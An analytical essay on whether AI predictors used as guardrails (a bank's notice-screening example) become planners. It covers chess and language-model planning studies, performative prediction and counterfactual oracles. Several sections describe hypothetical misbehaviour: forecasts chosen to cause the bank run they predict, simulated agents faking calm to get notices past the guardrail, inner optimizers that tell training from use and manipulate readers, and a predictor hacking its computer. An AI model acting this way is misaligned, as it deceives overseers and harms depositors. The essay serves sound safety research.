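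Keeping the forecast secret removes most of the problem, because once the guardrail lets a notice through, depositors can react only to the notice. But the forecast still determines which notices go out, and therefore which forecasts can be scored. A subagent that accepts Model M also still needs a reason to use it, and whether it has one depends on whether training rewards steering.

So the rebuttal holds for a predictor trained on old records, though by a smaller margin than Cohen and Hutter suggest. It fails by its own standard when the predictor gets live feedback on its published forecasts, because the simplest model that fits the data then includes the outside world.

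### Chess networks and search done in advance

Another reply to the attention argument is that a predictor might answer without much searching because the search took place earlier, during training or in the production of its training data. Yudkowsky's watch is a similar case. Designing a watch takes a lot of work, but that work is finished before anyone uses the watch to tell the time.

Chess offers a test because playing well seems to require looking ahead. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches through possible continuations, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one processor about 8,864 days. They then trained a neural network with 270 million parameters to predict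 these estimates. For a given position and move, the network assigns a probability to each of 128 ranges of winning chances. A separate step runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest expected chance of winning.

The table gives strength on the Elo scale, where a player who leads by 400 points scores about 91% against the weaker player. It also shows the share of 10,000 chess puzzles that each player solved. Leela Chess Zero is an engine whose neural network normally guides a search.

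| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter predictor | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move (its teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's move-choosing network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the predictor's training data, so memorization cannot explain its result. It had learned to approximate the outcome of a search without running one. But its teacher was more than 400 points stronger, so searching during play was still valuable.

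The network also played oddly when it was winning easily. Many moves then fell into the top range, and since it had no memory of its earlier moves, it could switch between different ways of winning and sometimes draw the game. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions. One would expect this switching from a predictor with a one-step chooser attached, since it keeps no plan from one move to the next.

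Later work has improved on these results and described them more cautiously. The 2024 network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues called grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run high and nobody has tested such networks in slow games. They took a newer Leela network, trained to copy a search's choices, and trained it further through self-play without search. In about 2,000 steps, its accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77% to 81% on checkmates in four moves. Because this training rewards winning, the result shows that a planner can improve without run-time search, but it is weaker evidence about predictors.

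Predicting what people will do is a closer match to the bank. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 79 million parameters to predict the moves of human chess players of different strengths, and it was right 57.1% of the time without searching. An older model with 355 million parameters was right 55.7% of the time without search and 55.9% with it, so search improved accuracy less than a better network design did, even though the newer network was much smaller.

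These results weaken the claim that good forecasts need search at the time of forecasting. How far they apply to the bank depends on the data. Labeling a bank run takes no search, because history shows whether it happened. But there have been far fewer bank runs than there are chess positions for Stockfish to label, and a predictor with few examples has more to gain from working things out when the question arrives.

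### Look-ahead inside a single pass

A network that runs no search program could still carry out a small search in its own layers, and researchers have found signs of this in Leela's network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the state it has when shown a slightly altered board. If the correct move then becomes much less likely, the replaced part carried information the network needed. Squares that mattered only for later moves influenced the choice of the first move. The effect reached the fifth move and, weakly, the seventh, counting both players' moves. In 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play, disrupting one line often made the network switch to the other.

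Comparing two lines of play and picking one is a form of planning. However, this network's training rewarded it for choosing moves as a search would, so look-ahead is less surprising there than it would be in a system that only forecasts. Cruz did not examine the predictor that Ruoss and colleagues trained.

The look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move Leela's network would have played after each of its 15 layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted the output toward safer-looking moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal state to counter that shift, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

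Leela's network has one output that chooses moves and another that forecasts the result of the game. In 97.0% of the puzzles the network got wrong, the forecasting output gave the position after the correct move a better chance of winning than the position after the chosen move. The comparison slightly favors the forecasting output, which evaluates the board one move later, but it still shows that a network can produce a good forecast and choose a move that doesn't match it.

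### Planning a rhyme

Language models are closer to the predictors people would use for a bank, and they too learn by predicting, one word or word fragment at a time. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 poems, activating features for a different word at the line break made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

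Three studies from 2026 looked for implicit planning in models that anyone can download and reached different conclusions about how common it is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states after first lines with one rhyme and after first lines with another, then added it at the end of a new first line. The second line usually took the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed at all. To check whether the words leading up to the rhyme had also changed, they removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It produced the new rhyme more often than chance. They conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters.

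*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter test, under which a model plans only if its representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the text before it to make it fit. The paper reports simple cases of planning in the Qwen-3 family. When a sentence was going to use the word "accountant", the 14-billion-parameter model represented that word early and therefore wrote "an" instead of "a", while the smallest models always wrote "a". In couplets, changing the rhyme features in the larger models moved the final word to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

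The two teams may disagree partly because they used different tests. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while they measured the effect of the earlier words, so those words could add little. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the earlier words were the only clue left.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that stored information is easy to mistake for a plan. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could identify the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. But when they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme, up to 63% of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, continued to take the rhyme from the last word of the first line rather than from the information stored at the line break.

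Training on prediction alone can therefore produce some planning. The plans in these studies cover only a few words of the model's own text, and their goal is a rhyme or a grammatical article. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a network draws on. Nothing in the results suggests that these heads compare different ways of thinking or model what happens after the text is finished.

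The trend in planning is more concerning than its current level, because both kinds that Hanna and Ameisen measured grew with model size, and the strongest models in use today are probably much larger than any in these three studies. Hanna and Ameisen also suggest a reason why training by prediction produces so little planning. The model always continues from the correct text during this training, so it never has to continue from a badly chosen "a". A model trained by reinforcement on its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes and is penalized when they lead to worse results, so it may face more pressure to plan. They did not test this, but if they are right, the training method matters as much as the forecasting task.

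### What forecasting contests show

AI systems can now forecast world events about as well as skilled people. In September 2026, they took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both humans and machines and had never been won by an AI (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. Ben Wilson treats this gap as a statistical tie in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points.

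Such bots mostly search for evidence. A typical bot uses a language model to look up recent news, draft several forecasts and combine them. It has to decide what to look up, so step 2 of the attention argument describes it well. Its choices also affect systems outside the computer before the forecast is complete, because it sends queries and receives pages in return. This violates the condition on which Cohen and Hutter based Model N.

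The damage is limited as long as the bot only reads. Looking up an article doesn't change it, so a slightly larger model in which queries only return text still fits everything the bot has observed. That model would stop fitting if the bot could email a journalist to ask about rumours at the bank, since the question might start a rumour. Designers can avoid this by giving a predictor a fixed archive to search, though its news will be less current.

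Contest results provide little evidence of how well a system can forecast its own effects. The questions are typically about things like elections, prices and wars, and one bot's answer almost never changes the outcome. A good score shows that a system can find and weigh evidence about the world, which is part of what a guardrail needs, but not that it can tell what its own notice would do to depositors. Organisers could test that by asking entrants about the effects of their own published forecasts, but training on the results would give entrants the kind of data that favours Model M.

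## Whether predicting people who plan requires planning

To forecast how depositors would react to a notice, a predictor has to forecast people who are making plans. A company treasurer with millions on deposit will read the notice, guess what other treasurers will do and decide when to move the money. According to premise 2 of the objection, nothing can predict the treasurer accurately without reproducing that planning. If so, every accurate predictor of human reactions contains a planner, however its designers trained it.

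### Taylor, Dewey and Christiano

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor's post *Notes from a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems* drew a detailed exchange on this point. Act-based systems are meant to serve their users' short-term preferences, for example by doing whatever the user would approve of, so they rely on predicting people. IssaRice, in *Possibility of act-based agents*, quotes the post's central claim that a predictor able to predict a person in a room must be using "some kind of consequentialist machinery internally". In the post, Taylor adds that designers would therefore probably need to understand consequentialist reasoning before they could build such a predictor.

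The researcher Daniel Dewey doubted that predicting people who plan requires planning, in comments collected in *All of danieldewey's Comments + Replies*. He expected people to build predictors for many kinds of systems without first understanding each kind, and asked why consequentialists should be different. Taylor, paraphrasing Nate Soares, answered that simulating a person's physics would take far too much computation. A practical predictor might instead infer what the person is trying to achieve, then use its own planning ability to work out how they would do it.

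Dewey thought there was an option in between, an approximate model of how the person thinks. Such a model could be far less detailed than the person's whole brain and still predict most of what they do. He argued that an AI wouldn't need hand-made planning faculties to predict planners, just as it wouldn't need weather faculties to predict the weather.

Taylor's reply focused on long tasks. A person answering a hard mathematical question breaks it into parts, and much of the skill lies in choosing parts that help. To reach the same answer, a predictor must also choose well, or it will waste computing time on useless parts. It would have to plan what to think about at least as competently as the person does, although its steps might look quite different. Taylor considered this clear when the person thinks for two weeks, but less clear when the person thinks for one minute, because shallow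 pattern recognition might then be enough.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, called the argument "mostly right". He expected predicting intelligent agents to require something consequentialist, and warned that designers who did not build it in would probably get it anyway, in a form they did not understand. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about what this meant for safety research. Taylor, who was trying to present the argument in its strongest form, was not fully convinced either.

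Dewey also noticed that Taylor had moved from the claim that predicting planners takes planning to the claim that predicting anything takes some choice of what to compute, which is the attention argument again. The mathematical example concerns the second claim, since the predictor plans only its own calculations.

### From a storm to two weeks of research

A system can be hard to predict even if it doesn't plan. Forecasting a storm, for example, can take enormous amounts of computation. Taylor thought that even weather prediction might need primitive planning, such as using a network to choose which simulations are worth running, but suggested that existing methods could probably provide it.

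Depositors plan, but a forecaster may be able to predict a crowd of them much as it would predict the weather. Suppose a bank has 100 depositors, and each withdraws once the queue reaches a certain length. Three withdraw whatever happens, four more when they see 3 people queueing, three more at 7, thirty at 15 and the remaining sixty at 40. The queue grows from 3 to 7 to 10 and stops. If a clumsy notice makes the group of thirty nervous enough to withdraw at 10 instead of 15, the queue grows from 10 to 40 and then to 100, and the bank has a run.

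A program can predict a bank run by counting how many depositors would tolerate a queue of a given length. The depositors did some planning when they set those limits, but the program can take the numbers from surveys and earlier queues. This method becomes less reliable when circumstances change. If the government doubles deposit insurance, people will reconsider, and the old numbers may no longer apply. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas. The program then has to work out how people would respond to a rule they have never faced, which is closer to doing their planning for them.

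A chess opponent's individual plans matter, but the network that Monroe and colleagues trained predicted 57.1% of human moves without searching. Searching for the best move can even make the forecast worse, since people often miss that move. The network would still do badly at forecasting a whole game. If each guess has an independent 57.1% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.4%. But a guardrail usually needs something like the probability that White wins, which a predictor can estimate without predicting the next ten moves.

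Negotiators are harder to predict because they adapt to the other side. Suppose the bank is seeking a rescue loan from a rival whose negotiator might want a deal, or might want the bank to fail so that the rival can buy its branches cheaply. The predictor can use Bayes' rule again to infer the negotiator's goal from their moves. Suppose it starts by giving the hostile goal a probability of 10%, and the negotiator then delays for a week, which 90% of hostile negotiators would do but only 20% of those who want a deal. The probability of the hostile goal rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or 33%. The predictor can take the 90% and the 20% from records of similar negotiations if there are many. If there are none, it has to work out what somebody with each goal would find useful to do, which requires planning from the negotiator's point of view.

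Finally, suppose an analyst at a hedge fund spends two weeks studying the bank's notice for a way to profit from its bond losses. A predictor can't describe the scheme the analyst will find without finding it too, so Taylor's argument is strongest here. But the guardrail only requires an estimate of the chance that the analyst succeeds and sets off a run. If one in twenty such analysts does, a predictor can give a well-calibrated forecast of 5% without knowing any finance.

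The 5% is the same for every notice, so it can't help the guardrail distinguish a notice that gives away a usable detail from one that doesn't. Making that distinction may take much of the analyst's own work. The guardrail could instead block every notice with a lot of detail, but that would cause more false alarms. So the case for planning inside the predictor is strongest when the harm depends on a discovery that nobody has made yet, and much weaker when it depends on familiar behaviour such as queueing.

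### Describing a plan, computing it and acting on it

A predictor can describe a plan without making one. It might forecast that a company's treasurer will move money on Thursday because treasurers at similar companies usually do so before a weekend. Or it might compute the plan in order to describe it, working through the treasurer's payment dates, fees and worries to find that Thursday is the best day. Acting on the plan would differ from both, because the predictor would choose an output, such as a distorted forecast, to help get the money moved.

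The harder cases in the series push a predictor from describing plans towards computing them, but none requires it to act on those plans. A chess commentator who works out Black's best attack has done the same search as Black and may still hope that White wins. Premise 4 is about systems that act, because a plan to gain resources or avoid shutdown has no effect until something carries it out.

This distinction depends partly on what people do with the output. If the bank's managers ask for the exact instructions the treasurer would send, and a program forwards the answer to the payment system, the payment system carries out the computed plan even though the predictor only answered a question. As with the red and blue cars, a predictor that can compute good plans also gives its owners most of what they need to build an agent.

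One might also worry that the many goals a predictor handles will merge into a lasting goal of its own. In the dialogue *context dependent consequentialism*, Jeremy Gillen claims that high capability implies long-term goals that stay the same across contexts, and that goals which vary with context are unstable once a system reflects on them. mattmacdermott, the other participant, finds parts of this argument shaky. There is a specific reason to doubt it for a predictor, because accurate prediction requires the goals to vary. A predictor that kept a treasurer's aims while forecasting a pensioner would get the pensioner wrong, and training would correct it. Designers can also mark goals as belonging to somebody else. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes an example from the Scientist AI proposal, which records uncertain text as "someone wrote X".

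### Planning well for the wrong goal

Taylor wrote that "a very accurate predictor will be safe", but worried mainly that a somewhat accurate one might not be. Such a predictor could be very good at planning towards an objective but mediocre at working out which objective a person has. It would then predict people's plans well during training, but in use it would occasionally produce a competent plan for something the person never wanted.

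Suppose the bank trains a system on 1,000 notices by its best press officer, who wants depositors to be calm and correctly informed. In quiet times, the notice that informs depositors best also keeps the most money in their accounts. Only two of the notices come from crises in which those aims conflicted. A system that wrongly models the officer as trying to keep money in the bank can therefore match the other 998. When the managers ask what the officer would write in a new crisis, that system drafts a skilfully misleading notice.

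Better planning can make a system with the wrong goal more dangerous. Compliance staff would notice a crude lie from a poor planner, but a strong planner would write something that gets past them. The danger falls only when the system also gets better at telling what people want.

One reply is that the worst mistakes are the easiest to avoid. Arbital's *Act based agents* notes that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they would not approve of being killed. This helps with catastrophes that everyone would recognise, but ruling out a misleading bank notice takes a finer understanding.

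Cohen and Hutter reply to a similar argument that they trace to the AI researcher David Krueger. Krueger's argument is that "achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler one and take control of humanity to ensure X. Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that a model in which people act like people in almost every context but like perfect optimizers in a few is a complicated account of human behaviour. They add that if a small change would turn the wrong explanation into a better one, an advanced learning algorithm will probably make that change.

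That works when the data contain cases that distinguish the two explanations. The bank's system has two such cases in a thousand, so correcting its mistake would improve its training score by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the data contained no crises, correcting the mistake would not improve the score, and the system could keep the wrong goal indefinitely.

The worry applies mainly to systems that people ask for plans, such as imitators and drafting tools. If a guardrail's predictor models the negotiator's goal incorrectly, it returns a wrong probability. That could let a harmful notice through, but a wrong probability is not a well-made plan for causing harm.

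### Whether a modelled planner could take over

Taylor also warned that if a predictor simulates consequentialists in enough detail, the simulated consequentialists might try to break out. For example, the bank's predictor might simulate a shrewd investor who would profit from a run. If the simulated investor suspected that a guardrail was running the simulation, he might pretend to be calm so that the guardrail would release the notice.

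This works only if the simulated investor behaves differently from the real one, who will withdraw as soon as the notice appears. The simulation would then be inaccurate, and training on what investors really did would penalize it. If the investor cannot tell whether he is real or simulated, and stays calm in both cases, the forecast is correct and the notice does no harm through him. So the simulated investor must recognize that he is simulated, and training must never correct the resulting error. That is possible for situations unlike anything in the training data, but it requires much more than a planner in the model.

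Yudkowsky made the broader claim on Twitter in January 2023 that a system able to simulate a human who reasons from ends to means has "the ability to do math and means-end reasoning" somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter consider an extended version of this argument, in which the reasoning subroutine discovers that controlling humans is the best way to achieve its ends, and then takes control of them. They object that the predictor needs only human reasoning, which is often a bit lazy, and not a reasoner that would commandeer every available resource.

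Cohen and Hutter's more basic objection is that running such a subroutine only changes the values of certain memory locations in one machine. The subroutine takes in a goal, a list of available actions and an account of how those actions affect the world, and it returns a plan. In their example, the plan is to manufacture computers by typing emails and using a bank account. The subroutine can work out every keystroke, but no computers get made unless something sends the emails and spends the money.

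An exception would be a subroutine told to achieve a goal by writing values into those same memory locations, because finishing the plan would also carry it out. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor only needs the subroutine to imitate people, who don't plan in terms of the predictor's memory.

This answer works well for a guardrail, which reduces everything its predictor computes to one probability. It is weaker for an imitator with a keyboard, because its predicted keystrokes are actually executed. The case for the imitator's safety then depends on the other objection, that it reproduces ordinary human planning and nothing stronger. Yudkowsky's point about ability holds in both cases, but the ability to plan does not establish that anything inside the predictor uses it to influence the outside world.

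In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano places the planner inside a hypothesis about where the data come from. In Cohen and Hutter's version of his argument, a good predictor considers many models of the world and favours those that fit past observations. In some of these models, intelligent beings somewhere else broadcast the observations on purpose. They suspect that a predictor may be simulating them and pick their broadcasts at random, hoping to match its data. Those who succeed gain credibility, then use it to slip in a "mistake" when that would serve their interests. In the bank's case, this hypothesis would match the whole record of past runs and then wrongly predict calm after one particular notice.

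Christiano's case rests on simplicity. The idea of intelligent beings who promote their own interests takes few words to state, so a predictor that prefers simple hypotheses should take it seriously. Cohen and Hutter compare it with a rival hypothesis that leaves the beings out:

- With the beings: describe the beings and their broadcasting, pick out our world from those they might imitate, and locate the data within it.
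- Without the beings: describe the same range of worlds directly, pick out ours, and locate the data within it.

Picking out our world and locating the data take the same number of bits in each version, so they cancel. The comparison then depends on whether describing the beings and what they do takes fewer bits than describing the range of worlds directly. Cohen and Hutter think the direct description is much simpler. They argue that intelligence alone would not lead anyone to broadcast like this, since the scheme uses a lot of resources, its success is impossible to check and the benefit is very abstract. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people ought to believe it about their own lives.

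Nobody has written out either description and counted the bits, so the comparison rests on judgement. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano thinks his argument is possibly but not probably correct for the advanced systems people will actually build. The amount of computation required is another reason to doubt the argument. If simulating the physics of one depositor takes too much computation for a practical predictor, simulating a civilisation that might be broadcasting the depositor is not a promising way to reduce it.

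The harm a hostile hypothesis could do also depends on how the predictor combines hypotheses. If it averages them by weight, a hypothesis with weight w can move the forecast by at most w. Suppose the honest forecast of a run is 20% if the notice appears and 5% if the bank stays silent. The guardrail from earlier, with its threshold of 1, blocks this notice because the log-odds differ by 1.56. A hostile hypothesis that predicts no run if the notice appears has no noticeable effect at a weight of one in a million. At a weight of one half, it lowers the forecast for that case to 10% and the difference to 0.75, so the guardrail lets the notice through. A predictor that relies only on its single best hypothesis has no such protection if the hostile one ever ranks first.

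### Forecasts that include the system's own later outputs

The bank rarely publishes just one notice. If Monday's announcement leads newspapers to ask questions, the same AI system will draft Tuesday's reply, and whether there is a run by Friday depends on both. The predictor then has to forecast what the AI system will write, and that system is a planner at least as capable as any depositor. The predictor's own forecasts also help determine what the system publishes.

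*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses the general problem of agents that are part of the world they model, and so need models small enough to fit inside it. Taylor gave a simple calculation of the difficulty in the exchange with Dewey. If a system runs every hypothesis up to l bits long for up to time t, it takes about 2ˡ × t time in total. But a hypothesis about the system itself also gets only t, so it has to predict a computation about 2ˡ times as long as its own, which is about a million times as long when l = 20.

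The system therefore cannot forecast itself by running a full copy, but it can use the kind of rough model that Dewey recommended for people, such as a record of how it answered journalists in the past. Working out its later notices exactly would take far more computation and look much more like planning. If the system compares 200 drafts a day and considers five public reactions to each, it has 1,000 combinations a day, and three days of notices give 1,000³, or a billion, possible sequences. To find out which drafts the system would choose, the predictor would have to run Karnofsky's loop on the system's own future outputs.

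Computing a plan is much closer to acting on it when a predictor forecasts its own system's behavior than when it forecasts someone else's. If the predictor works out a treasurer's plan, the treasurer will never see the result. But a forecast of what its own system will publish on Tuesday is a plan for that system, and only the design of the program keeps the drafting component from using it.

The predictor's expectations about what sort of system it is also matter. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario from the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a text imitator concludes that its recent outputs belong to a story about a superintelligent AI and continues as the story would. They reply that "humans on Earth wrote this" is normally a better explanation of the data, and that human authors don't know how to take over the world. But when a system forecasts its own notices, an AI did write them. Records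 of what it published before are better evidence than stories about AI, provided the system has not changed much since.

Designers can avoid most of this by having the guardrail assume that the bank publishes nothing after the notice under review. Suppose the risk of a run is 3% if Monday's notice has a sensible follow-up, 13% if silence follows it and 5% if the bank never publishes anything. Assuming silence, the notice raises the log-odds of a run by 1.04 compared with publishing nothing, so the guardrail blocks it. With the follow-up, the notice would have made a run less likely, and the guardrail would have allowed it. The predictor doesn't have to plan its own system's next moves, but here the bank loses a useful notice. Assuming that a human press officer will take over on Tuesday would do less harm, as long as one actually does.

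## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Depositors who can read the bank's forecasts will react to them as well as to its notices. Suppose that every morning the managers publish the estimated chance of a run, hoping that openness will calm people. A low figure may calm them, but a high one frightens depositors into withdrawing, which makes a run more likely.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Its example is a bank that estimates a loan applicant's risk of default. If the estimate is high, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic, crime and share prices can likewise change where people drive, where police patrol and what traders buy.

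Let p be the chance of a run that the bank announces, and f(p) the true chance once depositors have read the announcement. In this invented case, depositors ignore any figure up to 30%, become steadily more nervous above it, and panic at 70%:

- f(p) = 0.05 when p is at most 0.30
- f(p) = 0.05 + 2.35 × (p − 0.30) when p is between 0.30 and 0.70
- f(p) = 0.99 when p is at least 0.70

A fixed point is a forecast that is correct once people have reacted to it, so that f(p) = p. A forecast of 5% is a fixed point because depositors ignore it, and 99% is another because it causes the panic it predicts. A third lies between them at about 48.5%, the solution to p = 0.05 + 2.35 × (p − 0.30).

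All three forecasts are accurate, but they don't score equally well. The Brier loss, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. A correct forecast of p has an expected loss of p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

| Announced chance | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
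| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 48.5% | 48.5% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

No announcement has a lower expected loss than 99%. A predictor that picked the forecast with the best expected score would therefore announce 99% and cause the run. It would do so even without preferring bank runs, because the whole gain comes from making the outcome more certain. If panicking depositors caused a run only 90% of the time, the best high forecast would have an expected loss of 0.09, and the same predictor would announce 5%. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, mentions the extreme form of this worry, that dead people are much easier to predict than living ones.

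### Two training targets

Whether training produces such a predictor depends on where the data come from. Designers can minimise its error on data that an earlier model produced. For example, banks announce some figure p₀ for several years, record how often runs follow, and fit a new predictor to the records. Or designers can minimise its error on data that the predictor itself brings about, so that changing the forecast also changes the outcomes that count against it. The expected Brier losses are

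earlier model's data: f(p₀)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p₀))p²

own data: f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

Training reduces a loss by following its slope downhill. The two slopes are

earlier model's data: 2(p − f(p₀))

own data: 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

where f′(p) is how fast the true chance rises with the announced one.

The first slope depends only on the gap between the new forecast and the recorded frequency. No choice of p can change that frequency, so this target never rewards steering. The second slope has an extra term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), which rewards forecasts that make depositors' behaviour more predictable. When the announced forecast is 55%, the true chance of a run is 63.75%. Accuracy then contributes 2 × (0.55 − 0.6375) = −0.175 to the slope, and steering contributes 2.35 × (−0.10) = −0.235. Both push the forecast up, but more than half of the push comes from the reward for making a run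 more likely.

Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it fits the data it produces as well as any model could, so retraining would change nothing. They call it performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data it produces. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that a probability forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. All three of the bank's fixed points are therefore stable, but only the one at 99% is optimal.

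Avoiding the second target does not rule out a run. Suppose the bank starts by announcing 52% and retrains on the results each time. Its next forecasts are 56.7%, 67.7%, 93.7% and 99%, where it stays. If it starts at 45%, its next forecasts are 40.3%, 29.1% and 5%. Training never rewards the bank for causing a run in either case, and whether the risk climbs to 99% or falls to 5% depends only on the starting forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles on a single stable model if the loss is well behaved and the world responds weakly enough to the model. These depositors respond too strongly, since each extra point in the forecast between 30% and 70% adds 2.35 points to the risk. If the risk is also 5% when the bank announces nothing, a bank that first trains on records from years without published forecasts would start at 5% and stay there.

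A 2025 paper, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions influence the data. It adds that such predictions are often undesirable. The 99% forecast of the bank's failure is an example, since the forecast is accurate but the bank has failed.

### Could a predictor trained on old records learn to steer?

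Designers rarely aim for the second target. They usually fit a predictor to old records, which its answers cannot change. The 2022 LessWrong post *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, which defends the weak reading of premise 2, argues that such a predictor may still end up steering outcomes. It goes through a series of proposed fixes and explains the problem with each.

The most accurate possible system for predicting what a camera will record would take control of the camera, feed it a blank picture forever and defend it against anyone who might interfere. One fix is to ask the system what would have happened if it had given no answer, and to limit its objective to the current question. But the system could also affect the world through the computer it runs on, for example by hacking it, so controlling its answers isn't enough. Another fix is to give up on defining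 a perfect objective, train the system on a fixed data set, and never act on its outputs during training. Manipulation then can't improve the system's score, so training doesn't reinforce it.

The post's main objection to this last fix is that, after training, a sufficiently general predictor will be able to work out that people now read its answers. If it uses new abilities to pursue its old objective, as the post expects, it will then influence its readers in ways that reduce its errors. The post offers no fix for this. It also warns that the trained system might have a different objective altogether, especially if it operates in conditions very unlike its training.

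The commenter who expected training to eliminate partly developed planners replied that the post had confused the two training targets. Standard training never calculates how a change in the predictor would change the world, so it doesn't reward the predictor for influencing the world. But it does correct a planner that mistakes training for real use and distorts a forecast to influence readers who don't exist.

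To estimate the size of that correction, suppose a planner wrongly concludes in 1% of training cases that depositors will read its forecast, and announces 99% when the true chance is 5%. Each such mistake adds (0.99 − 0.05)² ≈ 0.88 to the expected loss, so the average loss rises by about 0.009. That is nearly a fifth of an honest predictor's expected loss of 0.0475, and gradient descent routinely removes much smaller errors.

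The post's author answered that a planner doesn't have to go through this stage. An inner optimizer (a goal-directed search that arises inside a trained model without anyone designing it) might behave exactly like an honest predictor while it is too weak to do anything else. Once it understands its situation, it may also be able to tell training from real use, and so never make the mistake. It wouldn't need to learn manipulation by trial and error, because it could work out a method the first time it had the chance.

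The commenter pointed out that old records also fail to rule out countless other strange systems, including a program that scores perfectly in training and crashes as soon as people use it. That leaves open why training would find the planner in particular. The post's explanation is that planning is general and hard problems favor general methods. But a system that has learned to limit its reasoning to the question would also be general, and the commenter thought it easier to learn not to plan such influence than to learn to hide the planning. The author conceded not knowing which of these training would favor.

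The objection from gradient descent is convincing for a predictor that learns gradually and makes mistakes. It is weaker if a model acquires a goal in one kind of training and only later starts to forecast, because the forecasting data may then never reveal the goal's effect on the model's answers. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider it plausible that predictors optimize for only one question at a time by default, but they know of no way to make this more likely. They also think training is unlikely to produce, by default, a predictor that ignores every effect of its own answers.

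### Forecasts for a world in which nobody reads them

Another approach is to change the question so that the answer cannot affect it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a "counterfactual oracle". Occasionally, at random, an erasure event hides the oracle's answer from everyone, and an automated system later compares it with what happened. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

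where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity in question, o is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average for an honest answer. If people read the answer, the reward is always zero, so influencing them earns nothing. The best strategy is to report what F would be if nobody saw the answer. For the bank, that is 5%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the forecast, a company earned a fixed profit between 0 and 25. If people read it, the company earned 70% of that fixed profit plus 60% of the forecast profit. A company with a fixed profit of 6 and a forecast of 6 therefore earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on read ones. Under the experiment's formula, a forecast that exactly matches the fixed profit is too low by 30% of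 that profit when people read it, which gives an average squared error of about 19 across the 26 companies.

Users sometimes want this inaccuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope the answers will prove false because somebody acted on them. The paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model world that the oracle uses for planning, so real users always get an answer. The oracle then depends on that model world being right about what happens when nobody reads the answer.

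In the original design, if 1% of forecasts are erased, collecting 500 usable examples takes about 50,000 questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that people must try a medical treatment during an erasure to learn whether it works. Similarly, to learn what a notice does, the bank must sometimes publish one while the forecast is hidden, which leaves that notice without the guardrail. Staff could screen those notices instead, but the predictor would then learn only about notices that look safe to staff. Depositors who are used to a daily figure might also take its absence as a bad sign.

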